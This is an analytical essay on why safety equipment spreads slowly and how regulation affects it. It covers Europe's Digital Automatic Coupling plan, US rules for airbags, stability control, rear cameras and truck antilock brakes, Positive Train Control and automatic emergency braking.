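Europeans have long known about automatic couplers. According to the encyclopedia article *Railway coupling conversion*, researchers have looked for one that would work with the Soviet coupler, and German builders have left room for an automatic coupler on all new freight wagons since 1976. According to a parliamentary question recorded by the German Bundestag (2021), which asks whether the current attempt will succeed, railways were supposed to introduce one in the 1970s, but that plan lapsed. A possible reason, based on the model, is that every national railway would have had to pay at about the same time for a change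 that none could benefit from alone. Germany's preparation lowered the cost of a later conversion (c in the model), but that was not enough to start one.

The new attempt is Digital Automatic Coupling, or DAC. When two wagons meet, the coupler joins them mechanically and connects the brake pipe, a power supply and a data line. Six rail associations signed a charter in Hamburg in early 2020 with the aim of converting Europe's wagons by 2030, according to another parliamentary question in the Bundestag (2020).

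The programme's planners describe nearly the same coordination problem as the one in the model. According to de la Haye's *Summary on draft DAC deployment funding/financing mechanisms* (2024), they assume that companies will not adopt DAC on their own initiative, because old and new wagons cannot couple, first movers bear high costs and risks, and the companies that pay are often not the ones that gain. Both railways and leasing firms own the wagons.

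The European Commission's *Digital Automatic Coupling* (2023), a cost-benefit analysis, divides the fleet by how wagons are used. About 250,000 wagons run in block or shuttle trains, which mostly stay together, so owners can convert them gradually. Another 210,000 move from train to train in changing combinations, and the analysis recommends converting all of them within two or three weeks. Planners call this the "big bang". Japan did essentially the same thing in fewer days and with far fewer owners.

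This may be possible. Planners want to prepare each wagon in advance so that the final step takes around 15 to 30 minutes, and a companion project has identified more than 1,400 possible workshops. Split evenly, 210,000 wagons would come to about 150 per workshop, or 7 to 11 a day. At half an hour per wagon, that is at most about five and a half hours of work a day on a single track. Getting every wagon to a workshop in the right fortnight, already prepared, would be harder.

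The financial case for digital automatic coupling looks weaker. The Commission's analysts put the initial investment at €11–15 billion. *Wirtschaftlichkeit, Finanzierung und internationales Potenzial der Digitalen Automatischen Kupplung* (Haise, Wiehle and colleagues, 2026), a set of questions from opposition members of parliament, cites an earlier German government estimate of €6.4–8.6 billion. The analysts expect benefits of 1.9 to 2.8 times the costs over 30 years, but only 0.5 to 1.0 times over ten years, the longest period that railway operators usually consider. About half of the benefits come from moving freight off the roads, and the railways would not fully capture those benefits.

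If b is smaller than c for the owners even after everyone has converted, no level of adoption makes conversion profitable, and a deadline alone would make them lose money. DAC has a coordination problem and, at least on a ten-year view, an ordinary profitability problem too. The industry has therefore asked for substantial public support as well as central planning. Japan gave private railroads similar aid on a smaller scale.

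By April 2026 the programme was well behind the charter. Engelmann (2026), in *DAC Migration Roadmap Review III*, reports that work on funding and the cost-benefit analysis had paused until trial trains produce real data, which he expects between 2027 and 2029. Most of the locomotive types the researchers examined had problems, such as excess weight or weak frames, that prevented an easy retrofit. Manufacturers would not supply engineering data without payment. Planners had begun to doubt that a single big bang was feasible, and Engelmann lists cancellation as a possible result if the equipment costs too much or the funding falls short.

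The trials will involve 95 locomotives and 1,600 wagons, according to Rollingstock World. If those wagons mixed at random with a fleet of 450,000, only about one coupling in 80,000 would join two of them, so they will have to run in separate trains. In September 2026, Germany offered nearly €36 million for further trials, according to Bahnblogstelle's *Bund fördert Pionierzüge mit digitaler Kupplung im Güterverkehr* (2026). That is well under 1% of the cost of a full conversion, which has no firm date.

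Standardisation is not settled either. The rail news site RAILTARGET warns that each manufacturer is proposing its own design, and that operators might have to stock up to four variants of some components. American railroads had a similar problem with rival couplers in the 1880s. According to the Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads*, part of the solution came in 1888, when the Master Car Builders obtained a partial waiver of the patent rights on the Janney-style coupler.

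### Other explanations for Europe

Europe might have kept its screw couplings because they were good enough. By Aldrich's figures, hand coupling killed 0.94 of every 1,000 British trainmen in 1889, against 1.73 in the United States. He attributes the greater danger of American railroad work partly to the heavy share of freight. In 1901, after American railroads had fitted automatic couplers, their rate was still slightly above Britain's, which had fallen gradually without an American-style law. An automatic coupler would therefore have saved fewer lives in Britain. But deaths cost railroads so little in this period that the difference probably mattered more to legislators than to managers. It explains the lack of a law better than the lack of voluntary adoption.

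Shorter European trains also reduce the value of a new coupler, because they don't need the extra strength that let Japan run trains about 50% heavier. The labour saved per wagon is still the same, since a wagon needs about one coupling per train however long the train is.

Low freight revenue makes any large investment hard. De la Haye describes margins in the industry as low or negative, and Bahnblogstelle's *EU-Schienengüterverkehr schrumpft 2025 das vierte Jahr in Folge* (2026) reports that EU rail freight fell by 1.8% in 2025, its fourth consecutive annual decline. Low margins and falling traffic are good reasons for railways to hesitate now, but they can't explain what the railways did in the 1970s.

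The number of railway owners seems to matter more than whether they are public or private. Some people blame state ownership for slow conversion, on the theory that public railways felt less pressure to cut labour costs, but state ownership made the conversion easier in Japan. One state railway can set a date and order the change, while two dozen have to negotiate it because a wagon that crosses a border has to work on both sides.

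Block trains offer a rough test of these explanations. Their owners could convert one train at a time without waiting for anyone else, so if coordination were the only obstacle, many should have done it. Apart from isolated cases, they have not. Block trains also couple and uncouple less often than other trains, so the traffic that is easiest to convert gains least. I read this as evidence that low value and the coordination problem both hold back conversion, and that a European deadline without subsidies would probably fail or slip.

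### Equipment that works alone

An airbag works regardless of what other cars have. If half of all cars have airbags, drivers get roughly half of the possible benefit. If half of all railcars have automatic couplers, the benefit is roughly a quarter, because both cars in a pair need one. Electronic stability control, elevator door locks and speed governors are like airbags. Stability control can also protect people a skidding car would have hit, whether or not their own cars have it. Positive Train Control, which can stop a train automatically, is closer to a coupler, because one railroad's locomotives have to work with another's track equipment.

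With a stand-alone device, there is no level of adoption after which the rest of the market will follow without a rule. Mass production may make airbags cheaper as more cars have them, but a buyer who would refuse an airbag at a given price when 10% of cars have one would still refuse it at that price when 90% do. The rule has to stay in force to ensure that those buyers' cars have airbags.

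## Did federal vehicle standards speed up airbags, stability control and rear cameras?

A rule can speed up adoption of a stand-alone device only by putting it in cars whose buyers would have gone without it or waited. Federal rules now require airbags, stability control and rear cameras in every new American car. Yearly sales figures suggest that the stability control rule brought adoption forward by several years in passenger cars and by much less in pickups and SUVs. Forecasts by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) are less informative and make the rules look almost irrelevant. HLDI estimates that driver airbags, which the law required, took 32 years to get from first sale to 95% of vehicles on the road, while antilock brakes, which no law required for most of that time, took 30.

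### How a federal vehicle standard works

In September 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required the federal government to write minimum performance standards for new vehicles. Each standard had to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms, so that a test could show whether a vehicle complied. The first of these Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) took effect on 1 January 1968. FMVSS 208 covers the protection of people in a crash, FMVSS 126 stability control and FMVSS 111 the driver's view to the rear.

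NHTSA publishes a proposal, takes comments and publishes a final rule that gives manufacturers time to comply. It often phases a rule in by setting the share of each manufacturer's vehicles that must comply each year. According to NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. No official approves a car before it goes on sale, but the agency buys and tests some models and can order a recall if they fail.

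In the test for FMVSS 126, the stability control standard, a machine steers a car sharply one way and then the other at 50 miles per hour. One second after the steering ends, the car must be turning at no more than 35% of its peak rate. This is a performance standard, but the rule also specifies part of the design by requiring the system to brake the wheels individually.

### Twenty-eight years of airbag rules

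An airbag is a folded cushion that a gas generator inflates within a few hundredths of a second of a crash. Regulators in the 1960s liked the idea because it would protect people even if they took no action. New cars had to have seat belts from 1968, but most people didn't wear them.

In July 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed "passive restraints", which would protect people in the front seats automatically, through airbags or some other device. By 1972 it had set a deadline of August 1975 for all new cars to have them. For cars built from August 1973, an interim rule let manufacturers use ordinary belts with an ignition interlock, and most did. The interlock kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up.

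Drivers hated the interlock, partly because a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. In October 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks, limited warning buzzers to eight seconds and gave itself the power to veto any passive restraint rule. The interim rule had spread interlocks to most models in a single model year, 1974, but manufacturers soon stopped fitting them after Congress ended the requirement.

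General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s and then gave up. One Secretary of Transportation dropped the deadline for passive restraints in 1976 in favour of a demonstration project, and the next restored it in 1977, with a phase-in from model year 1982. The Reagan administration rescinded the rule in October 1981, before it took effect. In 1977 NHTSA had expected manufacturers to put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic seat belts in the rest. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and owners could easily detach most of those belts permanently.

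Insurers sued, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* that the rescission was arbitrary. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered simply requiring airbags. In July 1984 Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule requiring automatic protection in 10% of each manufacturer's cars in model year 1987, 25% in 1988, 40% in 1989 and all in 1990. The rule would lapse if states with two thirds of the population passed seat belt laws that met federal criteria by April 1989. Many states passed laws, but too few met the criteria to cancel the rule.

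Manufacturers could still choose the device. HLDI found driver airbags standard on only 23% of vehicle series in model year 1990, the first year every new car had to have automatic protection. Light trucks, which the rule did not yet cover, account for some of the rest, but many manufacturers had chosen automatic belts, including shoulder belts that slid into place along a motorised track. Congress ended the choice in December 1991 by requiring airbags for both front seats in 95% of cars built from September 1996, in all cars a year later and in all light trucks a year after that.

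A performance standard had let manufacturers choose the cheapest device that passed the test, and airbags became universal only after Congress specifically required them. The statute probably sped up the later part of their adoption. By 1990, Chrysler had already made driver airbags standard in its American-built cars, and buyers were beginning to ask for them. Earlier changes to the deadline may have delayed airbags, because suppliers could not count on a market.

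Seat belts have saved far more lives than airbags. NHTSA estimated that in 2012 belts saved 12,174 people and frontal airbags 2,213, and that another 3,031 would have lived if everyone in a fatal crash had worn a belt. About one person in seven wore a belt in the early 1980s. By 2012, 86% did, according to *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015). The most valuable effect of the 1984 rule may have been the state belt laws it encouraged.

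### What HLDI's forecasts measure

HLDI records whether each model year of each vehicle series had a feature as standard, as an option or not at all. It joins these records to registration data to find how many vehicles on the road could have the feature. It then fits a probit model, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic:

p = Φ(β₀ + β₁ · calendar year + β₂ · model year)

Here p is the share of vehicles with the feature available, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a share between zero and one. For driver airbags and stability control, HLDI set the share at 100% from the model year in which the law required them. To predict the future fleet, the 2012 study assumed 10 million new vehicles a year and that vehicles of each age would be scrapped at past rates. The result is the cohort formula for the stock share, with estimates in place of known values.

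| Feature | First model year | Federal requirement | Forecast year for 95% of vehicles | Years from first sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antilock brakes | 1985 | none when HLDI made the forecast | 2015 | 30 |
| Side airbags | 1995 | not by name | 2026 | 31 |
| Driver airbags | 1984 | phased in from September 1996 | 2016 | 32 |
| Stability control | 1995 | all light vehicles from September 2011 | 2029 | 34 |

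Stability control has the longest timeline, 34 years, even though the law required it, but the law had little to do with most of that time. Sixteen years passed before the rule covered every new vehicle, and HLDI expected the remaining older cars to take another 18 to leave the road. The wait would be long for any device. Even when HLDI assumed that every vehicle from model year 2013 would have forward collision warning, it projected that coverage would not reach 95% until 2034.

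*New safety tech takes decades to hit entire car market* (2012) estimates that even a feature that was standard from the first day would need at least 24 years to reach the whole fleet. It divides 240 million vehicles by annual sales of 10 million, an HLDI figure that counts only vehicles registered in the calendar year that matches their model year. A fuller count of sales lowers the estimate to about 18 years, in line with the one based on S&P Global Mobility's figures.

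Counting from the first sale also hides what happened after the rule. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that side airbags took 10 years to reach 25% of registered vehicles and stability control took 16. HLDI forecast that going from 25% to 95% would take another 21 years for side airbags and 18 for stability control. Stability control started more slowly but was catching up, which is what a rule should cause. The comparison probably understates the effect of rules, because in 2007 NHTSA also added a test in which a car slides sideways into a pole, which manufacturers generally pass by using side airbags.

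Antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, look like the best evidence that the rules did not speed up adoption, but the older data overstate how quickly they spread. In 1990 they were available on 6% of registered vehicles and driver airbags on 3%. By 2010 both were available on 88%. HLDI counted a vehicle as having a feature even if the manufacturer only offered it as an option. In its 2024 update, HLDI estimated how many buyers had taken the options, and found that features reach half the fleet one to five years later than the older method implied. That method overstated the spread of antilock brakes more than that of airbags, because antilock brakes were a common option while most manufacturers fitted airbags as standard.

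Antilock brakes show that a safety feature can spread quickly without a rule, even with little evidence that it saves lives. HLDI notes that early research found no benefit. Owners still seem to have wanted the brakes, or manufacturers found them easy to sell. A rule matters most for devices that buyers undervalue, and the rapid adoption of antilock brakes is weak evidence of how quickly those devices would spread without one.

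HLDI has since pushed back its forecast date for stability control, from 2029 to 2032 in its 2015 update and to 2034 in its 2024 update, although the rule had not changed. In the later studies, HLDI assumes that cars will last longer. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, reports that the average age of passenger vehicles rose by 10.3% in ten years. HLDI had also found that vehicles with stability control stay on the road longer than those without it, but judged that small changes in scrappage would barely affect its forecasts.

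### A light that nobody was buying

The third brake light, mounted above the other two, gives a much clearer test. NHTSA proposed the lamp in January 1981 and required it on cars built from September 1985. No new car had one in model year 1984. Simons (2024), in *Cost and Weight Added by the FMVSS*, found it on 2.7% of cars in model year 1985, all of them Cadillacs, and on 100% in 1986. Almost no cars would have had the lamp without the rule, since manufacturers had shown almost no interest before the deadline. It cost about $13.50 a car in 2019 dollars, and it protects a driver mostly by helping the car behind stop in time.

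Manufacturers began installing the center high-mounted stop lamp on light trucks, which include pickups, SUVs and vans, in anticipation of a federal requirement. No light trucks had the lamp when NHTSA proposed extending the rule to them in May 1990. About 16% had it in model year 1991 and 33% in 1992, although the deadline was September 1993. An analyst who treated every installation before the deadline as voluntary would have credited the market with the lamps on a third of model year 1992 light trucks.

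### Stability control

Electronic stability control compares the driver's steering with how fast the car is turning. If the tail slides out in a left-hand bend, a computer briefly brakes the right front wheel, which pulls the car back into line. The system shares many parts with antilock brakes. Mercedes-Benz introduced it in the United States on luxury cars in the 1990s.

NHTSA proposed its stability control rule in September 2006 and issued it in April 2007. Manufacturers had to equip 55% of their light vehicles in model year 2009, 75% in 2010, 95% in 2011 and all of them in 2012. In model year 2010, 75% of passenger cars and 88% of light trucks sold had stability control, according to Simons. HLDI found it standard on 91% of vehicle series that year, but HLDI counts every series once, however many vehicles it sells. These high shares don't show that the rule was unnecessary, because 2010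 was already the second year of the phase-in.

The table below compares Simons's annual shares with a rough counterfactual. The counterfactual comes from logistic curves drawn through the shares in model years 2003 and 2007 (12% and 20% for cars, 8% and 49% for light trucks), with a ceiling of 100%.

| Model year | Cars, actual | Cars, projected | Light trucks, actual | Light trucks, projected | Share required |
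|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 30% | 23% | 62% | 64% | none |
| 2009 | 36% | 26% | 82% | 76% | 55% |
| 2010 | 75% | 29% | 88% | 85% | 75% |
| 2011 | 89% | 32% | 94% | 91% | 95% |
| 2012 | 100% | 36% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Light trucks stayed within a few points of their earlier trend, while cars departed sharply from theirs in 2010. The phase-in helps explain the difference. A manufacturer could count all its light vehicles together, so it could reach 55% mostly with SUVs and leave its cars until later. If cars and light trucks sold in equal numbers, the combined share was about 59% in 2009 and 82% in 2010, both slightly above the requirement, and about 92% in 2011, slightly below it. Manufacturers may have used credits for complying early, as Simons says they did under the rule for tyre pressure monitors.

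The projection for cars is probably too low. In its analysis for the 2007 rule, NHTSA used manufacturers' product plans to project that 71% of new light vehicles in model year 2011 would have stability control without a rule. If light trucks had followed their curve to 91% and cars and light trucks had sold in equal numbers, about 51% of cars would have had it. A new curve for cars through 20% in 2007 and 51% in 2011 reaches 90% in about 2017. Cars actually passed 90% just after 2011, so by this estimate the rule brought that point forward by five or six years.

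Even the product plans may partly reflect anticipation of the rule. In 2005 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a rule to reduce rollovers with stability technology, and the share of light trucks with stability control rose from 17% in model year 2005 to 49% in 2007. Some of that increase may have been an early response to the law. But SUVs roll over more easily than cars, and NHTSA had been publishing rollover ratings since 2001, so manufacturers also had commercial reasons to start with SUVs.

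Crash ratings are the main rival explanation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), HLDI's parent organisation, made stability control a condition of its Top Safety Pick award for 2007, within months of NHTSA's proposal. Ratings can change designs without a rule. IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019) reports that the share of tested vehicles with a good rating rose by about 2 percentage points a year in its oldest crash test, from 1995, and by 6 points a year in one introduced in 2012. But the share of cars with stability control doubled in 2010, three years after the institute changed its award and the same year the legal requirement rose from 55% to 75%. The ratings may explain much of the growth before 2009, but the doubling in 2010 looks like an effect of the rule.

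Simons uses a simpler method to separate the effect of the rule from that of the market. He treats the share of new vehicles equipped in the model year of NHTSA's proposal as the voluntary share and attributes every later increase to the rule. For stability control, this makes 20% of systems in cars and 49% of those in light trucks voluntary. Keeping the share fixed overstates the rule's effect on light trucks, whose makers were already adding the system quickly. But the method also counts any response to the 2005 law as voluntary, which would understate the effect of federal action.

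### Rear cameras

Congress ordered a rear visibility rule in 2008, mainly to stop drivers from reversing over children. NHTSA proposed the rule in December 2010 and issued it in April 2014. It applied to 10% of vehicles built from May 2016, 40% from May 2017 and all of them from May 2018.

Manufacturers installed rear cameras much earlier than the phase-in required. Simons reports that the share of new cars with cameras rose from 12% in model year 2011 to 44% in 2014 and 87% in 2016. The share of light trucks rose from 25% to 63% and then 87% over the same years. This was partly because dashboard screens became more common. In 2010, a complete camera system cost about $186 (in 2019 dollars), but only about $61 in a vehicle that already had a navigation screen. Manufacturers could also see the rule coming for years, and redesigning a model once is cheaper than adding a camera later. Either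 explanation fits the sales figures, so Simons seems to give the rule too much credit by attributing every increase after 2011 to it.

Parking sensors offer a rough comparison because no federal rule has required them. HLDI found that in model year 2014 cameras were standard on 31% of vehicle series and optional on 57%, while sensors were standard on 24% and optional on 55%. By model year 2023 cameras were standard on 98% of series, but sensors were standard on only 53% and optional on another 40%. Automakers had already made both devices widely available, and the camera rule extended cameras to buyers who would not have paid extra for them.

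The gap between cameras and sensors is smaller among vehicles on the road. HLDI estimated that about 57% of registered vehicles had a rear camera in 2023 and 47% had parking sensors. It expects cameras to reach 95% in 2040 and sensors in 2043. According to the National Safety Council's summary, HLDI's 2025 update projects 78% for cameras and 68% for sensors by 2029. If cameras would have spread at the same pace as sensors without the rule, it brought 95% coverage forward by about three years. The true gain could be larger, since the rule may have encouraged manufacturers to sell the two devices together, or smaller, since buyers may like cameras more.

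Rear cameras appear to have greatly reduced backover deaths among children, but they can't explain the whole decline. Lewis (2025), in *Backup camera mandate linked to sharp drop in child backover deaths*, describes research presented at a paediatrics conference that found a 78% fall in deaths since the requirement. Only 57% of vehicles had a camera in 2023, and some of those had one before the rule took effect. Even if a camera prevented every such death, and allowing for the fact that people drive newer cars more, the spread of cameras after 2018 would account for only part of the fall. Other changes, or year-to-year swings in a small number of deaths, must account for the rest.

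### Why a late rule gains so little

HLDI twice estimated how much sooner a rule would spread front crash prevention, which warns the driver of an imminent collision or brakes automatically. In 2012 it forecast that the feature would reach 95% of vehicles in 2050 without a rule and in 2034 if every new vehicle had it from model year 2013, a gain of 16 years. In 2015 it forecast a date of 2045 without a rule and a gain of only six years from a mandate for 2016 models.

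Half of the lost ten years came from HLDI expecting the feature to spread faster without a rule, because manufacturers had offered it on 12% of series in model year 2010 and 42% in 2014. The other half came from the date with a rule moving from 2034 to 2039. The hypothetical mandate started three years later, and HLDI now expected the fleet to take 23 years to turn over instead of 21.

A regulator who waits for proof that a device works therefore loses much of the benefit a rule could bring. But an early rule may require a device that doesn't work well yet, and HLDI's forecasts don't account for faults or bad designs. Regulators never issued a rule for 2016 models. Instead, twenty manufacturers promised to make automatic braking standard on nearly all their vehicles by late 2022. In its 2024 update, HLDI predicted that 95% of registered vehicles will have front crash prevention in 2044.

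### Lives saved and cost per car

Safety equipment has saved many lives, whatever prompted manufacturers to fit it. NHTSA credits its standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* summarises Kahane's earlier count to 2012, in which seat belts account for 329,715 lives saved, more than half of the total. It also cites an NHTSA estimate that stability control had saved almost 6,200 lives at a time when most cars on the road still lacked it.

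These totals include more than the effect of the rules, because Kahane's count covers equipment that manufacturers fitted before a standard required it and improvements that no standard required. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) separates the effect of the rules from voluntary changes and attributes 63% of the net benefits to NHTSA's requirements. It uses the same frozen baseline, so the 63% depends on the assumption that voluntary adoption would have stopped growing in the year of each proposal.

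Simons estimates that all the equipment covered by federal standards, whether manufacturers installed it voluntarily or not, added $2,428 to the average new car in model year 2019 and $2,269 to the average light truck, in 2019 dollars. That was about 9% of the car's price and 6% of the truck's. Stability control accounted for about $103 of the added cost, not counting the antilock brakes it needs, and a rear camera system cost about $132 in a vehicle that didn't already have a screen.

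The cost of each device fell as manufacturers made more of them. Simons estimates that stability control cost $268 in model year 1998 and $131 in 2007. These figures come from a learning curve, in which cost drops by a set percentage each time total production doubles, rather than from yearly price records. A rule that raises production should therefore make a device cheaper sooner, including for people who would have bought it anyway. The rule's saving on stability control was modest because manufacturers had already sold millions of systems before it took effect. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that critics, including some in Congress, still blame advanced safety technology for higher car prices.

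## What happens when a rule arrives before the equipment is ready?

American lawmakers and regulators have sometimes set deadlines for safety equipment that wasn't ready. A court struck down the rule for antilock brakes on trucks, Congress put back the deadline for Positive Train Control on railroads by up to five years, and NHTSA has proposed giving carmakers two more years to provide automatic braking at highway speeds. Stability control and rear cameras, by contrast, already worked when NHTSA required them. A rule can still succeed when the equipment isn't ready. No carmaker was selling a catalytic converter when Congress set strict emission limits in 1970, but most new American cars had one by model year 1975.

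### Truck antilock brakes

When a heavy truck brakes hard, its wheels can lock and slide. A sliding tyre has almost no sideways grip, so the driver may lose steering, or the truck may jackknife, with the trailer folding against the cab. An antilock system uses wheel sensors and a small computer to release the brake briefly when a wheel is about to lock.

In June 1970 NHTSA proposed requiring trucks with air brakes to stop from 60 mph within 217 feet without leaving a 12-foot lane or locking any wheel for more than a moment. The resulting standard, FMVSS 121, set criteria for antilock brakes on trucks that had them, but NHTSA maintained that the standard did not require them. In practice manufacturers could not pass without them, because stopping within the allowed distance took stronger front brakes, and stronger brakes lock wheels more easily.

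By 1973, ten companies were competing to supply anti-skid systems and were spending about $60 million on tooling, according to Commercial Motor's *Anti-skid equipment is big business in USA*. Truck sales rose by a quarter in the first half of that year, partly because operators wanted to buy before the deadline. NHTSA postponed the rule several times and eventually lengthened the permitted stopping distance to 293 feet. The rule took effect for trailers in January 1975 and for trucks and buses in March.

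Many of the antilock systems failed in service. In *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit reported that Consolidated Freightways, a large haulier, had checked some of its trailers and found 65% of the antilock devices malfunctioning. General Motors found 59% out of action, and Consolidated found 48% in a second survey in March 1976. These checks covered few vehicles. Radio interference could make the brakes fail without warning. Some warning lights flashed constantly, so drivers disconnected them. Greyhound disconnected the antilock systems on its new buses as soon as they arrived.

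A truck whose antilock system had failed could be more dangerous than an older truck, because its front brakes were still stronger. NHTSA had little idea how often this happened. More than a year after the rule took effect, its lawyers admitted that the agency had done no compliance testing. It had relied on manufacturers' testimony, the absence of crash reports and tests of three tractor-trailers.

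The court suspended the truck rule on 16 January 1976, and the Supreme Court reinstated it on 29 January. According to Commercial Motor's *Chaos in USA*, manufacturers had by then begun building trucks without antilock brakes. In April 1978 the Ninth Circuit ruled that FMVSS 121 had been "neither reasonable nor practicable" when it took effect and struck down the 60 mph stopping distances. It accepted that trucks needed better brakes but barred NHTSA from requiring antilock systems again without convincing evidence that they were reliable in use. Hayes and Megginson (1978), in *Electronic Braking System*, feared that the rule would be abandoned like the seat-belt interlock. They blamed the opposition mainly on misunderstanding and dislike of regulation, but the failure rates suggest that users understood the systems well enough.

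### Did the first truck rule delay antilock brakes?

Antilock production collapsed after the ruling. A-C Spark Plug, a General Motors division, went from making about 180,000 units a year to about 500 by 1984, according to NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995). The rule had created nearly all of the demand, and hardly any truck buyers paid for the device once they had a choice, so the fall alone doesn't show that the rule did damage.

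Engineers learned from the failures. In *Drive Axle Antilock for Heavy Vehicle Stability*, Kramer, Roper and Trachman presented a simpler system with a single sensor, which they said was more reliable and more resistant to radio interference than the systems built for FMVSS 121. Freightliner brought antilock brakes back to American heavy trucks in 1987, according to *Antilock Brake Systems for the North America Truck Market* (1990).

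Much of the improvement, however, came from better components. Blakemore (1984) explains in *Engineer's notebook* that a wheel can begin to lock within 30 milliseconds, while early control valves took at least 50 to react. By 1984 some valves took about 10. Better tooling would not have made the early valves fast enough.

Western Europe, which had no such rule in the 1970s, is a rough guide to what would have happened in the United States without one. Only about 4.5% of Western Europe's trucks and tractors had antilock brakes in 1987. European regulations began requiring them on newly approved models of heavy truck in October 1991, five and a half years before the American requirement returned. The first American rule therefore probably delayed adoption by a few years, rather than by the 22 years between the two American deadlines. The delay could be longer if Blakemore is right that the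 American experience also made European legislators and fleets cautious.

NHTSA prepared its second rule differently. Between 1989 and 1991 it ran a trial of 200 tractors with antilock brakes in ordinary fleets, and only nineteen components failed. Congress ordered new rulemaking on truck brakes in 1991. In March 1995 NHTSA required antilock brakes on new tractors from March 1997 and on new trailers and other air-braked trucks and buses from March 1998. Unlike the performance standard of the 1970s, the new rule required the device outright. It also added a test of braking in a curve, required lamps to warn of malfunctions, and did not call for such aggressive front brakes. NHTSA (1995) noted that December that truck and brake manufacturers generally accepted the requirement, though they asked for changes to the details. The new rule succeeded where the earlier standard had failed because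 the equipment now worked.

The delay also reduced safety less than regulators would have guessed. Before the second rule, NHTSA engineers had estimated from German crash reports that antilock brakes would prevent about 9% of tractor-trailer crashes. Allen (2010), in *The Effectiveness of ABS in Heavy Truck Tractors and Trailers*, found a 3% reduction in all crashes and no statistically significant reduction in fatal ones. Jackknifing fell sharply, but in fatal crashes, trucks with antilock brakes rear-ended other vehicles more often.

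NHTSA lost six of the ten court challenges to its rules between 1968 and 1978, including Paccar. Mashaw and Harfst argue that these defeats helped drive the agency away from technology forcing, because judges wanted real-world proof of devices that nobody yet used. This criticism applies less to Paccar than to most of the other defeats, because trucks with antilock brakes had been on the road for three years by 1978 and NHTSA could have collected the proof.

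### Positive Train Control

Positive Train Control stops a train automatically when its engineer fails to. Congress mandated it in October 2008, a month after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. Railroads had until the end of 2015 to install it on main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous chemicals. According to METRO Magazine's *FRA Announces Full Implementation of PTC on U.S. Railroads* (2020), the systems must prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains running through switches left in the wrong position.

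Most freight railroads chose a system in which a computer on the locomotive receives signal information and speed limits by radio and finds the train's position by satellite. The computer calculates the train's stopping distance, warns the engineer and applies the brakes if the engineer doesn't respond. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, already had a different system on parts of its north-eastern route in 2008, but nobody had one that worked across the whole network.

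Railroads faced two problems that had little to do with whether the braking software worked. The locomotives needed radio frequencies, and Congress had not set any aside. The large freight railroads bought licences in the 220 MHz band through a jointly owned company, while commuter railroads had to find their own frequencies, which was difficult in crowded areas such as New York. Railroads also needed to put up more than 20,000 antenna poles, and in 2013 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio, held up construction until it had agreed a way to review the poles' effects on historic and tribal sites.

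The equipment also had to be interoperable, meaning that one railroad's locomotives had to work with another's track equipment, which created a problem like the one with couplers. A train has protection only if its locomotive and the track have compatible equipment, so a railroad that finished early still ran some trains without protection. The requirement covered 41 railroads, including seven large freight companies and 28 commuter lines, according to AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines*. Other companies' trains also ran on these railroads' tracks and needed compatible equipment.

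By 2015 the railroads were far from finished and warned that they would stop carrying passengers and dangerous chemicals on unequipped lines rather than break the law. Congress responded that October by moving the deadline to the end of 2018. Railroads that had installed all their hardware, obtained their frequencies and met other conditions could get up to two more years. The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that the systems were operating on all 57,536 required route miles, two days before the last possible deadline and just over twelve years after Congress first required them.

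The work cost the railroads roughly $10–15 billion, or about $175,000–260,000 per route mile. In *The Wrong Track*, a brief for the International Center for Law & Economics, Stout (2026) argues that Congress locked in a technical specification before the technology had matured and ruled out potentially better alternatives. (The centre takes money from companies, including some with an interest in its positions.) The cost and the repeated extensions are real, but the lock-in claim is doubtful, because Congress specified the accidents to prevent, and Amtrak and the freight railroads met the requirement with different systems. The need for interoperability probably restricts new designs more than the statute does, and railroads would have faced it even if adoption had been voluntary.

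Meeting the deadline did not show that the equipment was reliable. In December 2020, the Amtrak Office of Inspector General reported in *Amtrak Expects Positive Train Control will be Interoperable with Other Railroads* that Amtrak still could not fully measure the reliability of its positive train control system.

### Automatic emergency braking

In March 2016, twenty carmakers, which together sold nearly all American cars, promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on almost all their light vehicles by September 2022. NHTSA estimated that the promise would make the system standard three years sooner than a formal rule would. The companies largely kept the promise, and about 90% of new cars now have some form of it. The promise may not explain all of the increase, because front crash prevention was already spreading quickly before they made it.

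The promised system only had to slow a car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by at least 5 mph in both. A car that approached a stationary target at 25 mph and hit it at 15 could therefore pass. Neither test involved pedestrians.

Congress ordered a binding rule on automatic emergency braking in 2021, and NHTSA issued FMVSS 127 in 2024 with a deadline of September 2029. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph. They must also brake when a crash is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian, and pass pedestrian tests in the dark. At the same rate of deceleration, a car needs about six times as much road to stop from 62 mph as from 25, so its sensors must detect obstacles from much further away. They must also avoid mistaking a bridge or a sign for an obstacle, since sudden braking on a highway can cause a crash.

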